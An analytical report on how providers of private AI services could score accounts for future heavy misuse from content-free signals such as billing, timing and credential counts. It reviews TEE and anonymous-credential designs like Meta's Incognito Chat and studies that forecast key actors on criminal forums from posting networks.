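# Scoring AI accounts for future heavy misuse without reading their prompts

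## What a private AI service hides from its provider

A private AI service is one whose operator either deletes what users type once the model has answered, or runs the model on hardware meant to keep the operator from reading it. Hospitals, banks and law firms want such services because they cannot hand patient files or client papers to an outside company that might read them. The same protection covers customers who use the model to write malware or run frauds in bulk. On an ordinary service, the provider can search conversations for such misuse. On a private one, it can search the text only before deleting it, or not at all. If an account sends several thousand requests in a week and the provider can read none of them, it needs other information to judge the account.

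In some designs, the provider of a private AI service may still know a fair amount about an account, including when its requests arrive, how long they are, the payment method and the network address. Each of these is a content-free signal, a measurement of an account that doesn't require access to its prompts or the model's answers. A provider can combine such signals into a risk score, a number that ranks accounts by how likely they are to misuse the service in a stated future period, such as the next thirty days. The provider most wants heavy misusers to rank near the top. A heavy misuser is an account, or a group of accounts under one operator, responsible for a large volume of use that breaks the service's rules on serious harm. The definition includes groups because one operator may spread the work over two hundred accounts, and it excludes a user who asks one alarming question and never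 returns.

A provider detects misuse by finding a request that broke the rules, which a reviewer can later check. A forecast concerns requests that nobody has sent yet, so the provider can only test it by waiting. This difference is less clear when the provider uses content-free signals, because even a score for misuse already under way gives only a probability, without the offending text as evidence. Because heavy misusers are rare, even a good forecast will be wrong about many of the accounts it flags. Forecasting also requires a history of observations from the same account, and some private services deliberately prevent the provider from linking those observations.

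### Three grades of privacy

The mildest grade is zero data retention (ZDR), a provider's promise to discard prompts and answers once it has processed a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) sets out the company's terms for eligible customers of its API, the interface through which a company's own software sends requests to a model. OpenAI promises to keep neither prompts nor responses after processing, to give its staff no access to them for review, and not to train on enterprise data unless the customer opts in. Its software still receives the text in readable form, because the model and automated safety systems have to process it. Those safety systems have so far evaluated each interaction by itself, but Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI previewed in August 2026, extends the checks across related interactions. The one exception to deletion is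 images that OpenAI's systems flag as apparent child sexual abuse material. The law obliges OpenAI to report such material, so it keeps the flagged images and has people review them, whatever the customer's retention terms.

ZDR limits the storage of prompts and responses, and the customer relies on the provider to comply. The provider can still store which account sent each request, when it was sent, how many tokens it used (the word fragments that models process and providers bill for), and what the safety software concluded.

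In a stricter grade of private service, the operator cannot read prompts at all. The model runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of a server whose memory the processor encrypts so that neither the operating system nor the company's own administrators can inspect what happens inside. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, a post on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, explains that such hardware separates the party that runs the chip, a cloud company, from the party that secures it, the chip's maker. The customer's software encrypts a prompt, and the TEE decrypts it, runs the model and sends back an encrypted answer. The customer still logs in, pays an invoice and connects from a network address, so the provider knows whose traffic it is carrying and when, but not what the traffic is about.

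That holds only where the provider deals with the user directly. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which a gateway, such as an app or a reseller, passes encrypted prompts to the company that runs the sealed machines. The account that company could score then belongs to the gateway, which serves thousands of people the company doesn't know.

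The strictest grade adds a relay and anonymous credentials to the sealed hardware. The relay, run by a different company, hides the user's network address from the provider. The credentials let a user prove they are allowed to use the service without revealing which user they are. The provider then cannot read a request or tell which account sent it.

### How Meta's Incognito Chat works

The best documented service of this strictest kind is Incognito Chat with Meta AI, which Meta announced on 13 May 2026 for WhatsApp and its separate Meta AI app. Christakis and Swire (2026), in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, report that the chat is text-only, that Meta does not store it, and that it disappears when the user leaves. The service runs on Private Processing, a platform Meta had already used for about a year to summarise WhatsApp messages and suggest wording. Meta's white paper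 *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last revised in October 2026) describes the platform in detail.

Before a phone sends anything private, it uses a process called remote attestation to check what software the sealed machine is running. When the machine starts, its AMD processor computes a fingerprint of the firmware and the core of the operating system. The software then fingerprints each further layer it loads, down to the application. The phone sends a random number with its request to connect. The machine returns a report that binds together the fingerprints, the random number and an encryption key it has just generated, and the processor signs the report with a key specific to the chip. The phone checks that the signature traces back to AMD, that the random number matches, that the firmware is recent enough, and that the software's fingerprint carries a signature from a public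 log kept by another company, Cloudflare. Only if every check passes does the phone send the user's question, encrypted so that only that machine can open it.

Meta could still write a version of the software that copies messages out, but it would have to register that version's fingerprint in the log, where outsiders can find it. Meta has committed to giving researchers the programs that match the logged fingerprints. The models and their standing instructions stay private, although their fingerprints are logged too.

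Attestation protects the text of a request, and a relay hides the sender, using a protocol called Oblivious HTTP. The phone wraps its request in a second layer of encryption that only Meta's gateway can remove, then sends it to the relay, which Fastly operates. The relay removes the phone's network address and forwards the rest. Meta's gateway removes the outer layer, checks for a valid credential, picks a sealed machine and passes on the inner package, which the gateway cannot open. Fastly can therefore see the address but not the request, while Meta can see that some entitled user has sent something.

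The credential has to prove entitlement to the service without identifying the account. Schemes of this type usually rely on blinding. The phone picks a random value *t* and maps it to an element H(*t*) of a mathematical group. It multiplies that element by a secret random number *r* and sends *r*·H(*t*) to the provider, which knows the account at this stage. The provider multiplies by its own secret key *k* and returns *k*·*r*·H(*t*). The phone divides out *r* to get *k*·H(*t*). Later, through the relay, the phone presents *t* with proof that it holds *k*·H(*t*), and the provider can recompute that value from *t* to confirm that its own key produced it. The provider cannot match the credential to the account that collected it, because when it issued the credential it saw only *r*·H(*t*), which could have come from any *t*.

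A provider could cheat by using a different *k* for each user. In Meta's system, phones guard against this by validating credentials with keys they fetch from a third party, currently also Fastly, so that everyone gets the same keys.

Meta's white paper lists the ways information can still leak. For some features, once the phone has been assigned a sealed machine, it connects to that machine directly over Meta's network, and Meta may then see the user's IP address. Web search is another leak. When the model needs fresh information, it writes a search query that leaves the sealed environment as plain text and passes through Meta's ordinary servers to a search engine. Meta limits these queries to 100 characters each and five per prompt, and users can turn web search off. Meta therefore handles some readable text from private chats, but with no user identity or account attached.

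### How well the seal holds

Two security firms examined the platform before Incognito Chat came out. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. Several made attestation pass when it should have failed. The system loaded a configuration file after taking the fingerprint, so a malicious insider at Meta could have used a setting in that file to start extra code that logged every message, without phones detecting it. The fingerprint also left out the tables that list a machine's hardware for the operating system, so a false table could have introduced a fake device with access to protected memory. Attestation reports at that time contained no random number from the phone, so someone who broke into one sealed machine once could have replayed its report indefinitely from a server anywhere.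 Before launch, Meta fixed 16 of the 28 issues completely and four partly. It deliberately left the other eight unfixed, all of them low-severity or informational.

The second firm, NCC Group, spent 115 person-days auditing the message-summarising service in 2025. According to Christakis and Swire, it confirmed from the source code that the service keeps no data between requests, but noted a remaining risk that Meta and the relay company could break the anonymity by pooling what they know. Neither audit examined Incognito Chat itself, so they are good evidence about the shared foundations but weaker evidence about the chat product built on them.

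Civil-liberties groups doubt that sealed hardware is a sound basis for privacy. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights organisation, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) contrast the mathematical guarantees of end-to-end encryption with AI features that need a company's server, and question whether sealed hardware on that server solves the problem. They find AI that runs entirely on the user's own device less worrying. *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, says more bluntly that confidential cloud computing has "shaky foundations", above all against an adversary as powerful as Meta. These doubts have some merit, because Meta owns the building that houses the sealed machines and concedes in its white paper that the graphics processors now in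 use don't encrypt their memory or the links between them. Meta relies on packaging, speed and physical security to make interception impractical.

Miller describes two break-ins at smaller providers, both of which came to light in November 2026. At Phala, which offers only sealed processing, attackers got into a server running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, an attacker used a flaw in software inside the sealed environment to run malicious code between 6 and 8 November. This was possible because an administrative route had no password. Miller knows of no professional audit of this software, apart from one in 2025 of a component that both companies use.

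These doubts matter a great deal to a user with secrets but change little for account scoring. A provider that broke into its own sealed machines to inspect a suspicious customer would destroy the privacy it sells, and it can't base a monitoring programme on a security flaw that attackers could exploit. It is therefore sensible to assume that the machines stay sealed and that the provider can use only the information outside them.

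### What stays visible

The table lists what each grade of private service does not hide from the provider. Several entries, especially those on token counts and refusals, are inferences from the designs rather than statements by the companies.

| Signal | Zero data retention | Sealed hardware, known customer | Sealed hardware, relay and anonymous credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of prompts and answers | Software processes it once, then deletes it | Hidden | Hidden |
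| Identity | Known for every request | Known for every request, though it may be a reseller's | Known at sign-up and when the provider issues credentials |
| Payment | Known, tied to use | Known, tied to use | Known at purchase, not tied to requests |
| Network address | Visible | Visible, or the gateway's address | Visible to the relay company; to the provider only where a feature connects directly |
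| Timing | Per account | Per account | For the service as a whole |
| Token counts | Per account | Per account if the sealed software reports them for billing; otherwise a rough guess from message size | Totals at most |
| Tool calls (searches and other actions by the model) | Per account | Only calls that leave the sealed environment | Only calls that leave it, with no account attached |
| Refusals by the model | Per account, as a count or flag | Only if the sealed software reports them | Not per account |

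The middle column depends heavily on what the provider programs its sealed software to report. Billing by the token, for instance, requires the software to report a token count for each customer. Attestation also lets a customer who can inspect the software check exactly which numbers leave it.

Meta's filters let out only log messages of types its developers have approved in advance, numerical counters for the service, and coarse readings of processor and memory load. Meta also hides the volume of traffic between the main program and any model that classifies what users write, because an observer could use it to guess how the model classified the text. Exporting a count of refusals for each user would sharply conflict with this design.

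Sealing the hardware hides the text and possibly some counts, but the provider can still see the account's history. Anonymous credentials hide that history as well. To score an account, a provider needs a series of observations linked to it, and in Meta's design no single place holds both the account's name and the request. If one user sends four hundred requests between three and four in the morning, Meta's gateway receives four hundred valid requests mixed in with all the others. If a credential can be used several times, Meta might be able to link the few requests that use the same one, but it would not learn whose they were.

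The provider still knows whom it is dealing with at sign-up and when it issues credentials. At sign-up, it can look at a phone number, a payment card or the age of an existing account. Meta limits the rate of access with credentials that work a finite number of times, after which the phone has to request more. If an account has collected *m* credentials and each is good for *n* requests, the account has sent at most *m* × *n* requests. An account that collects fifty times as many credentials as other accounts stands out, even though Meta cannot tell when or for what they were used, or whether the person who collected them was the one who used them.

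The provider also has fewer ways to act. It can refuse to issue an account more credentials, but it cannot identify and block that account's next request, and credentials already issued stay valid until the user spends them or the provider changes its keys. A low usage limit for everyone may well be more useful here than a score, because it restricts each account's volume without requiring the provider to guess who is dangerous, though it does nothing about an operator who signs up many times.

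### Where each grade is in use

Zero data retention is an established option for business customers. OpenAI offers it to eligible API customers and in August 2026 promised to keep offering it for its most capable models. It said that some recent deployments of frontier models had required customers to let the provider retain sensitive content for safety monitoring. Anthropic announced a related scheme for enterprises in September. According to *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), the scheme keeps customers' data in their own cloud accounts under their own keys, and Anthropic was aiming for general availability later in the autumn.

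The largest AI companies are only now beginning to offer sealed hardware to customers they can identify. On 25 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a pilot of Private Inference, which keeps prompts and answers encrypted except inside attested, isolated hardware. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a small group of business customers has access and others can register interest through a form. It also reports that OpenAI is still adding computing capacity and has given no date for general release. The product page lists the feature as an alpha version, and OpenAI had not announced a price. Because these businesses deal with OpenAI directly, OpenAI will know whose sealed traffic it is handling.

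Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, offers dedicated capacity under the name Model Vault. Dedicated servers keep one customer's traffic apart from another's. Hiding that traffic from the operator also requires sealed hardware and attestation, so a buyer of any dedicated service has to check for both.

Smaller companies, such as Phala, offered sealed processing earlier. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many model providers, handles roughly 25 trillion tokens a day by Miller's figures. It sent Phala between 40 and 75 billion of them daily, or 0.16 to 0.3 per cent, until 11 November, and has sent none since. OpenRouter had disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, after a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who tried to use them. Consumers can use Confer, a chatbot run by Moxie Marlinspike, who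 is known for the encrypted messenger Signal. *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’* (Constantin, 2026) describes Confer as a chatbot whose conversations only the user can read.

Meta put the strictest grade into WhatsApp, which gives it the widest potential audience. Apple announced Private Cloud Compute earlier, in June 2024, and Christakis and Swire regard it as essentially the same pattern. The blog post *private ai clouds are the future of inference* counts Google among the companies with a private AI cloud by late 2025. Among smaller providers, OpenGradient's *Private LLM Inference* documents an API that combines attested hardware with an Oblivious HTTP relay and takes payment over a blockchain.

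Meta's product is poorly suited to bulk misuse because users type their messages into a phone app, and a conversation isn't kept after they exit. Someone who wants to automate thousands of requests a day will look for an API, and large AI companies that offer private API access still have the customer's name, billing records and a log of when requests arrived.

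## Forecasting successful vendors on a criminal market without reading posts

An AI provider that scores accounts from its usage log has few ways to check the scores, because it cannot read what the flagged accounts went on to do. Researchers who study criminal markets can sometimes check their predictions more easily, because a few of those markets displayed how much each vendor had sold. In *Early warning signals for predicting cryptomarket vendor success using dark net forum networks*, Boekhout, Blokland and Takes (2024) asked whether police could have identified the most successful vendors on one such market, Evolution, using only who posted on its forum, where and when. They also asked whether the same records could identify vendors before they became successful.

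Evolution was a cryptomarket, a website where people trade illegal goods for cryptocurrency and which they can reach only through software such as Tor that hides their location. Earlier attempts to find key actors on such sites, the forum members who play an outsized part in the criminal activity, often relied on the wording of posts, which fails once criminals encrypt their messages. The project behind the study sought early warning signals that would still work on encrypted messages, according to Leiden University's project page, *Predicting crime in dark web forum networks*. Politie & Wetenschap, a Dutch programme for research on policing, funded the project.

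### The market and its sales records

Evolution opened in January 2014 and sold drugs alongside stolen card data. It had a marketplace, where vendors listed their goods, and a forum, where they advertised and customers discussed them. The site held buyers' payments until orders went through, so its administrators controlled that money. The site disappeared in March 2015, and the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2015) reported that the two administrators, known as Kimble and Verto, had apparently left with bitcoins that some vendors valued at more than $12 million.

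While the site was running, outsiders repeatedly copied its pages into a public archive, which holds 96 copies of the forum and 115 of the marketplace. Boekhout, Blokland and Takes (2023) turned these copies into a clean dataset, described in *A large-scale longitudinal structured dataset of the dark web cryptomarket Evolution (2014–2015)*, with 514,256 posts, 21,986 users who posted at least once, and 4,275 vendor names.

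The archive has no identifier linking forum accounts to vendor accounts, so the researchers matched them by username. This is sensible because a vendor who advertises on the forum wants customers to recognise the name. The matching worked for 2,586 vendor names, or 60.5 per cent, and those vendors made 74.6 per cent of all recorded sales. A vendor who never posted, or who posted under a different name, doesn't count as a vendor in the study. The results therefore show how well the forecasting method finds vendors who used the forum under their trading name, and the share of all Evolution's vendors that police would have found must be lower.

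The marketplace displayed exact sales counts only from May 2014. Before that, it gave each vendor a rank representing a range of sales ("Expert" meant up to 256), so the sales figures for the first four months are the least reliable. To estimate a vendor's total at the end of a month, the researchers assumed steady daily growth between the nearest copies before and after that date. They counted sales rather than revenue, and they point out that a hundred sales of one product can be worth more than a thousand of another.

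Boekhout and colleagues then took 15 monthly snapshots, from the end of January 2014 to the end of March 2015. Each snapshot includes every post up to that date, since a vendor's reputation builds up over the whole period. For each snapshot, they made two rankings of the vendors who had already posted on the forum, one by sales so far and one by sales from then until the end of the data. The top fifth of the first ranking are the top current vendors, and the top fifth of the second are the top future vendors.

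The forecast period therefore varies by snapshot. It is more than a year for the first snapshot and only a few weeks for the one at the end of February 2015. A provider's risk score needs to cover a stated period, but the study has no recall figures for a fixed period.

### From posts to a network

A forum topic is a sequence of posts, so the researchers had to infer who was responding to whom. They drew a link from the writer of a later post to the writer of an earlier one in the same topic if the posts were at most ten places and one month apart. The later post also had to be its writer's first since the earlier one. Someone who posts five times in a row after a vendor's message is therefore linked to the vendor only once for that message.

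Each link has a weight, which is meant to model the chance that the later post was a direct reply. It depends on *t*, the number of days between the two posts:

w(*t*) = 0.2 + 0.8 × (e^(3(7 − *t*)/7) − 1) / (e^3 − 1), for *t* up to 7, and 0.2 after that.

An instant reply gets a weight of 1, a reply after one day 0.71, and a reply after three and a half days 0.35. Any reply after a week or more gets 0.2.

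Every post after the first also creates a link of weight 0.5 to whoever opened the topic, however old the topic is. If a buyer answers a vendor's opening post a day later, the buyer's link to the vendor weighs 0.71 + 0.5 = 1.21. Each time the same buyer posts after the same vendor again, the new weight adds to the old, so the total reflects how much the two have interacted. The full data contained about 2.5 million separate links, or 974,508 after repeated links were merged.

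Some of these links mean very little, because two people who post in the same busy topic within a few days of each other get one even if neither read what the other wrote. The limits of ten posts and one month are also a matter of judgement. In the supplement to their 2023 preprint of *Early warning signals*, Boekhout and colleagues tested these settings by changing them one at a time and then several together. Moving the time limit anywhere between a week and three months hardly affected the results, and none of the combinations they tried overturned the main findings. On a market that doesn't publish its sales, police would still have to choose settings without any sales data to tune them against.

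### Seven ways to rank a user

The study compares four measures of a person's position in this network with three simple counts of activity. None of the seven requires reading a post.

| Measure | What it computes for each user |
|---|---|
| Post activity | The number of posts the user has written |
| Topics started | The number of topics the user has opened |
| Topic engagement | The total number of posts, by anyone, in the topics the user opened |
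| In-degree | The number of different people with a link to the user, because they posted soon after them or in a topic they opened |
| Harmonic closeness | The sum of 1/distance to every other user, ignoring the direction and weight of links |
| Betweenness centrality | How often the user lies on the shortest paths between other people |
| PageRank | The chance of finding a random walker at this user, if the walker follows links and sometimes jumps elsewhere |

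The activity counts are used because vendors open topics to advertise, and customers come to trust a name they keep seeing. Topic engagement is probably also linked more directly to sales, because many of the posts in a vendor's topic are feedback from buyers. If so, the measure partly reflects past sales, which would help it identify current success more than future success.

Betweenness needs a fuller explanation. Take a user *u* and any two other users, *v* and *w*. Let σ(*v*,*w*) be the number of shortest paths from *v* to *w*, and let σ(*v*,*w*|*u*) be the number of those that pass through *u*. The betweenness of *u* is the sum of the fractions over all such pairs:

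B(*u*) = Σ σ(*v*,*w*|*u*) / σ(*v*,*w*)

In a network of five people, A and B are linked, C and D are linked, and V is linked to all four. Leaving V out, there are six pairs: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. AB and CD are linked directly. For each of the other four pairs, the only shortest path runs through V, so V has a betweenness of 4. Everyone else has a betweenness of 0.

Now suppose B and C also become linked, so they no longer need V to reach each other. A can reach C equally well through B or V, and B can reach D equally well through C or V, so V gets half a point for each of those pairs. Only A and D still depend entirely on V. V's betweenness falls to 2, and B and C get half a point each.

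V could have reached the original score of 4 with only two posts, one in a topic with A and B and one in a topic with C and D, so a count of posts would not show that V was special. On a market, somebody in V's position may be known to groups of customers who don't otherwise meet, such as buyers in different countries or of different goods.

On Evolution the calculation also used the direction and weight of links. Paths could run only from later posters to earlier ones, and the length of each step was 1 divided by the link's weight, so stronger ties counted as shorter distances. The buyer whose link to a vendor weighs 1.21 is about 0.83 from that vendor, while a single link between two posts a week or more apart has a length of 5.

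### How many top vendors the rankings caught

On average, vendors scored higher than other users on all seven measures. The average vendor's betweenness was seven to eleven times the average non-vendor's, but this ratio is less informative than it seems because a few people have enormous betweenness while nearly everyone else's is tiny. Police can't use an average to decide whom to investigate, so the more useful test is how well each measure helps them shorten the list of suspects.

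For each month, the researchers ranked all users who had posted by then and flagged the top 20 per cent. Recall is the share of top vendors who were flagged. The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of flagged users instead, but this must be a slip. Even at the end of the data, there were only about 517 top vendors (a fifth of 2,586) and about 4,400 flagged users (a fifth of 21,986), so the printed formula could never give more than 12 per cent. The reported figures are far higher and fit the definition in the text. Because there were so many more flagged users than top vendors, most flagged users would not have been top vendors even with a perfect ranking.

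Topic engagement was the best single measure. In its best months, flagging the 20 per cent of users with the highest topic engagement caught about two thirds of the top current vendors, compared with about a fifth by chance. Flagging by topic engagement caught fewer of the top future vendors. In-degree and harmonic closeness generally did worse than any of the three activity counts. PageRank did better than post activity from May 2014 and about as well as topics started. From July, betweenness did better than both counts and came close to topic engagement.

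Adding up the posts in each person's topics worked at least as well as building a network. The case for betweenness therefore depends on whether it catches top vendors that the activity counts miss. The table shows, for each network measure, the share of the top vendors it caught that none of the three activity counts caught, averaged over the months.

| Network measure | Missed by all activity counts, current success | Missed by all activity counts, future success |
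|---|---|---|
| In-degree | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| Harmonic closeness | 4.1% | 4.6% |
| Betweenness centrality | 5.6% | 9.4% |
| PageRank | 1.2% | 3.0% |

Betweenness added the most, but the gain is modest. It caught at most about two thirds of the top current vendors, and the 5.6 per cent of its catch that it added amounts to fewer than four in every hundred top current vendors. For top future vendors, it added at most about six in a hundred. Police who used only topic engagement would gain more from adding betweenness, because topic engagement misses 11 per cent of the top current vendors whom betweenness catches and 16 per cent of the top future ones.

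Together, betweenness and the three activity counts caught around 75 per cent of the top current vendors and 65 per cent of the top future vendors. These figures aren't directly comparable with the two thirds for topic engagement, because each of the four lists contains 20 per cent of users and the combined list contains more. Some of the improvement comes from flagging more people.

Betweenness seems to add vendors worth finding. Among vendors with between 10 and 100 posts in September 2014, those identified only by betweenness had generally sold more than those identified only by topic engagement. The difference was larger for future sales, and it also appeared in other months, though it was weaker in some.

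Most of the top vendors that every measure missed had posted little. The missed vendors made up over 30 per cent of the top vendors but wrote less than 10 per cent of that group's posts. In September 2014, every vendor above a threshold of somewhat under 100 posts was flagged on both betweenness and topic engagement. Below that threshold, vendors with higher sales were more likely to be flagged. The flagged vendors' share of the top vendors' sales was generally 10 to 20 per cent higher than the share of top vendors flagged.

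Boekhout and colleagues argue that these misses shouldn't discourage police, since other methods would also struggle with quiet vendors. That is fair for methods that analyse the text of posts, which need posts too. But a vendor can apparently do well while posting very little, which is a problem for anyone who wants to stop the trade. The dataset paper has some evidence that such success became more common. In November 2014 an international police operation, Onymous, closed six other cryptomarkets, and Evolution grew quickly afterwards. From then on, vendors without a matching forum account took a rising share of sales. The researchers suggest that the newcomers may have felt less safe advertising on the forum, or may not have needed to because their old customers followed them from the closed markets.

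Topic engagement and betweenness perform about equally well as long as police falsely flag no more than about 20 per cent of the other users. Beyond that, topic engagement is clearly better. In every snapshot, about 70 per cent of users have a betweenness of zero, so the measure can't rank them against each other. Betweenness is also much weaker when the target is all vendors rather than the top fifth. Topic engagement still predicts these vendors best, followed closely by the number of topics started.

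The researchers acknowledge that, in practice, police couldn't investigate even a fifth of a forum's users. They have in mind a cheap intervention, dissuading vendors from continuing, which doesn't work on the biggest vendors but might work on the larger group below them, so they report the share of vendors caught and give less attention to whether the few largest are among them.

### The top of the lists in September 2014

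For September 2014, the study lists the 25 highest-ranked users on each of the two best measures. Ten people are on both lists, so there are 40 different people. On the betweenness list, 56 per cent had already made sales or later did, compared with 64 per cent on the topic engagement list. For each list, the odds of getting so many vendors by chance are less than one in a million. Beating chance is a weak test, though, and the top two users on the betweenness list are odd. The forum labelled the first a troll and eventually banned the second, and they had 45 and 44 sales respectively.

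The lists also include people who mattered to the market without selling much. Together they contain three of the four administrators in the site's history, and the fourth had stopped being active within a month of the site's founding. Kimble ranks ninth on betweenness and Verto 24th on topic engagement, six months before both reportedly ran off with the money. The betweenness list includes five of the nine moderators who had registered by then, compared with two on the topic engagement list. Police could have identified most of these people from the titles next to their names, but their presence on the lists suggests that the measures pick up general importance on the forum. Some of the top places are therefore wasted for a user who wants to find vendors.

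Some of the vendors on the lists were already enormous, while others had barely started:

| User | Place on betweenness list | Place on topic engagement list | Sales by end of September 2014 | Later sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kalashnikov | – | 7 | 3,029 | 2,214 |
| Yasuo | 6 | 1 | 2,420 | 1,790 |
| Grandeur | 16 | 3 | 1,735 | 622 |
| SkypeMan | – | 19 | 585 | 5,078 |
| elmachico777 | 12 | – | 49 | 240 |
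| Gold | 23 | – | 21 | 216 |
| Trippyy | 15 | – | 8 | 464 |

Later sales by everyone on the topic engagement list total 10,857, compared with 4,069 for the betweenness list. SkypeMan alone accounts for almost half of the topic engagement total. For stopping as many future sales as possible with 25 investigations, topic engagement was much the better method in this month, but the gap would have been much smaller if SkypeMan had sold far less.

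### Did the signal come early?

Boekhout and colleagues claim that betweenness in particular is an early warning signal. They think a vendor first becomes well placed in the network and then, after a delay, sells more. If they are right, police could act before most of the harm is done.

Part of their evidence is that, in the last months of the market, the gap in average betweenness between the top current vendors and the rest grew, while the gap for top future vendors shrank. The other measures didn't show this pattern. The researchers attribute it to people who had become central earlier and were now making their sales, so they counted as top current vendors rather than top future ones.

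This is plausible but indirect. In those months the "future" had shrunk to a few weeks of trading, which makes the top future vendors a noisier group. That alone can't explain why betweenness behaved differently from the other measures, but betweenness also has the most extreme outliers, so a few people can change its average a lot. In July and August 2014, the second fifth of current vendors had a higher average betweenness than the top fifth.

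A larger difficulty is that successful vendors tend to stay successful. In the September lists, twelve people were in the top fifth for current sales and eight were in the top fifth for future sales. Seven of those eight were already top current vendors. SkypeMan, for example, had already made 585 sales, though most of this vendor's sales were still to come. The one exception, Trippyy, had 8 sales at the time and 464 later.

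The count of one slightly understates how well betweenness did, because it depends on where the top fifth ends. The sales figures imply a cut-off above 240 and no higher than 268 future sales. elmachico777, who made 240 sales after the first 49, just missed it, and so did Gold. A slightly lower cut-off would give three newcomers instead of one, all of them on the betweenness list and none on the topic engagement list. This agrees with the finding about moderately active vendors, but it is based on only three people in one month.

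A stronger test would exclude vendors who were already selling a lot, and check whether those with high betweenness among the rest went on to outsell the others. It would also need to look a fixed period ahead, so that results from different months could be compared. The study's future recall figures combine established big sellers with vendors who had sold little so far. The figures are good evidence that the measures can identify people who will sell a lot, but most of those people may be selling a lot already, so they are weak evidence that police could spot a big vendor before the first big month. Boekhout and colleagues leave open how far ahead the signal might work.

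The forecast is useful to police who can't see sales figures, even if it mostly identifies vendors who already sell in bulk. Vendors who will keep doing so are still worth finding, and on most markets nobody outside knows who they are.

### One market, and only once it had matured

These results come from a single market, Evolution, which closed in 2015. Boekhout and colleagues expect them to hold elsewhere, since most cryptomarkets use their forums in much the same way and betweenness has done well on other criminal networks, but studies of other forums would have to test this. Evolution was also unusual in publishing sales counts, which made the test possible.

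The researchers chose among versions of each network measure partly by how well they performed on the Evolution data. For betweenness, they tried versions with and without direction and weights, and reported the one that did best in preliminary tests. They had no second market on which to confirm the choice. This probably makes the network measures look slightly better compared with topic engagement, which has no settings to adjust.

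The researchers also estimate that the copies are missing roughly 8 per cent of posts, including those in closed parts of the forum. The data doesn't include private messages between buyers and vendors. The copying went badly between early September and early November 2014, which includes the month of the published top-25 lists. Most of the lost topics were short, at around four posts each, so losing them probably didn't change the rankings much.

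The network measures also took time to become useful. In the first months there were few posts and the pattern of links kept changing, so recall fluctuated between snapshots. Topic engagement was the most consistent of the seven. Betweenness became dependable only in July 2014, about six months after Evolution opened and eight months before it shut down.

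## Evidence from other criminal forums: activity, private messages and deals

Most criminal forums don't publish sales figures as Evolution did, so studies of other forums have used different outcomes: whether the police took an interest in someone, whether a post led to private messages, or how many deals a member registered. This makes their scores hard to compare, but the studies can still show whether the same kinds of signal recur.

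### Hackers of interest to the police

Hackforums is an English-language hacking forum that opened in 2007 and has a reputation for attracting teenage novices. In *Characterizing Eve* (2018), Pastrana, Hutchings and colleagues studied a copy of it with more than 30 million posts by 572,000 accounts. They counted members as key actors if they could link them to cybercrime. They took 49 names from reports of arrests or prosecutions and nine from the security company Flashpoint. They found the rest themselves: 22 people who interacted closely with those already on the list, 35 who wrote or passed on remote access trojans (programs for controlling someone else's computer), and 15 who appeared in lists of popular tools. They matched 113 of these 130 people to accounts.

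They used logistic regression to compare the 113 with about 245,000 other members who had posted more than five times. This method estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from several measurements. The measurements included days of activity, reputation points, posts in each section of the forum, and the h-index, which academics use to rate each other's publications. A member has an h-index of 10 if ten of their threads have at least ten replies each. The h-index is close to topic engagement, except that one very long thread can't raise it much.

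Each extra point of h-index multiplied the odds of being a key actor by 1.195, so a member with an h-index of 15 had about six times the odds of an otherwise identical member with an h-index of 5. Posts in the hacking, market and coding sections raised the odds slightly, while posts about gaming or currency exchange lowered them. Counting posts doesn't require reading them, although the section a post appears in already shows roughly what it is about.

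The regression found only 12 of 108 key actors. (The researchers had removed five members whose records distorted the fit, and the drop from 113 to 108 implies that all five were key actors.) The paper gives the false error rate as 0.00 per cent, which in a pool of this size means that at most twelve people were wrongly flagged, so at least half of those flagged were known key actors.

Grouping members by activity, reputation and network position found many more key actors. The smallest of the 14 groups had 223 members, of whom 22 were key actors. The base rate among all members studied was about one in 2,200, so key actors were over 200 times more common in this group (a lift of over 200). This group and the two with the next highest shares of key actors contained 5 per cent of members and 85 of the 113 key actors, a recall of 75 per cent. That recall is inflated because the three groups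 were chosen after seeing where the key actors were. Even with this advantage, more than 99 per cent of the members in these groups were not known key actors.

Key actors differ greatly, which is part of the difficulty. Five averaged about 18,000 posts each, but another 24 averaged only 413.

The researchers then used text to check 285 new candidates suggested by the content-free methods. A program extracted 28 typical words from the threads each candidate had started, and kept candidates who shared enough vocabulary with the known key actors, including at least two hacking terms. Eighty passed. Of the 10 candidates that the regression, the grouping and the network analysis all suggested, 7 passed, compared with 34 of the 165 that only the grouping suggested. Agreement between methods therefore seems useful, though ten people is a small sample. A manual check found that all 80 were offering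 or asking for things like malware and stolen accounts, but that is a fairly easy test to pass on a hacking forum.

Pastrana and colleagues say they aim to predict who will eventually interest the police. But they measured activity over a member's whole time on the forum, which may include months after the offence that put the person on the list, and they tested the regression on the same people they fitted it to. Their results are good evidence that many key actors look different from other members, but not of how early the difference appeared.

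### A forum for game cheats

In *From playing games to committing crimes* (2019), Hughes, Collier and Hutchings adapted the same tools to MultiPlayer Game Hacking (MPGH), a forum where people discuss cheating in online games and trade cracked accounts. It had 478,000 members, of whom 84,000 had posted more than five times. The researchers had little information about police activity there, so they chose 84 key actors by hand. Some had released hacking tools or advertised booters, which are services that knock other people offline. Others had only released ways to bypass anti-cheat software, which may be legal, but the researchers thought it could lead to later offending.

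Some of the study's 32 measurements came from the wording of posts, such as their sentiment or whether they expressed thanks. A logistic regression identified 31 per cent of the key actors and wrongly flagged about 0.01 per cent of everyone else. The model included 15 of the measurements, only three of which came from text. Each additional point of h-index multiplied the odds of being a key actor by 1.231.

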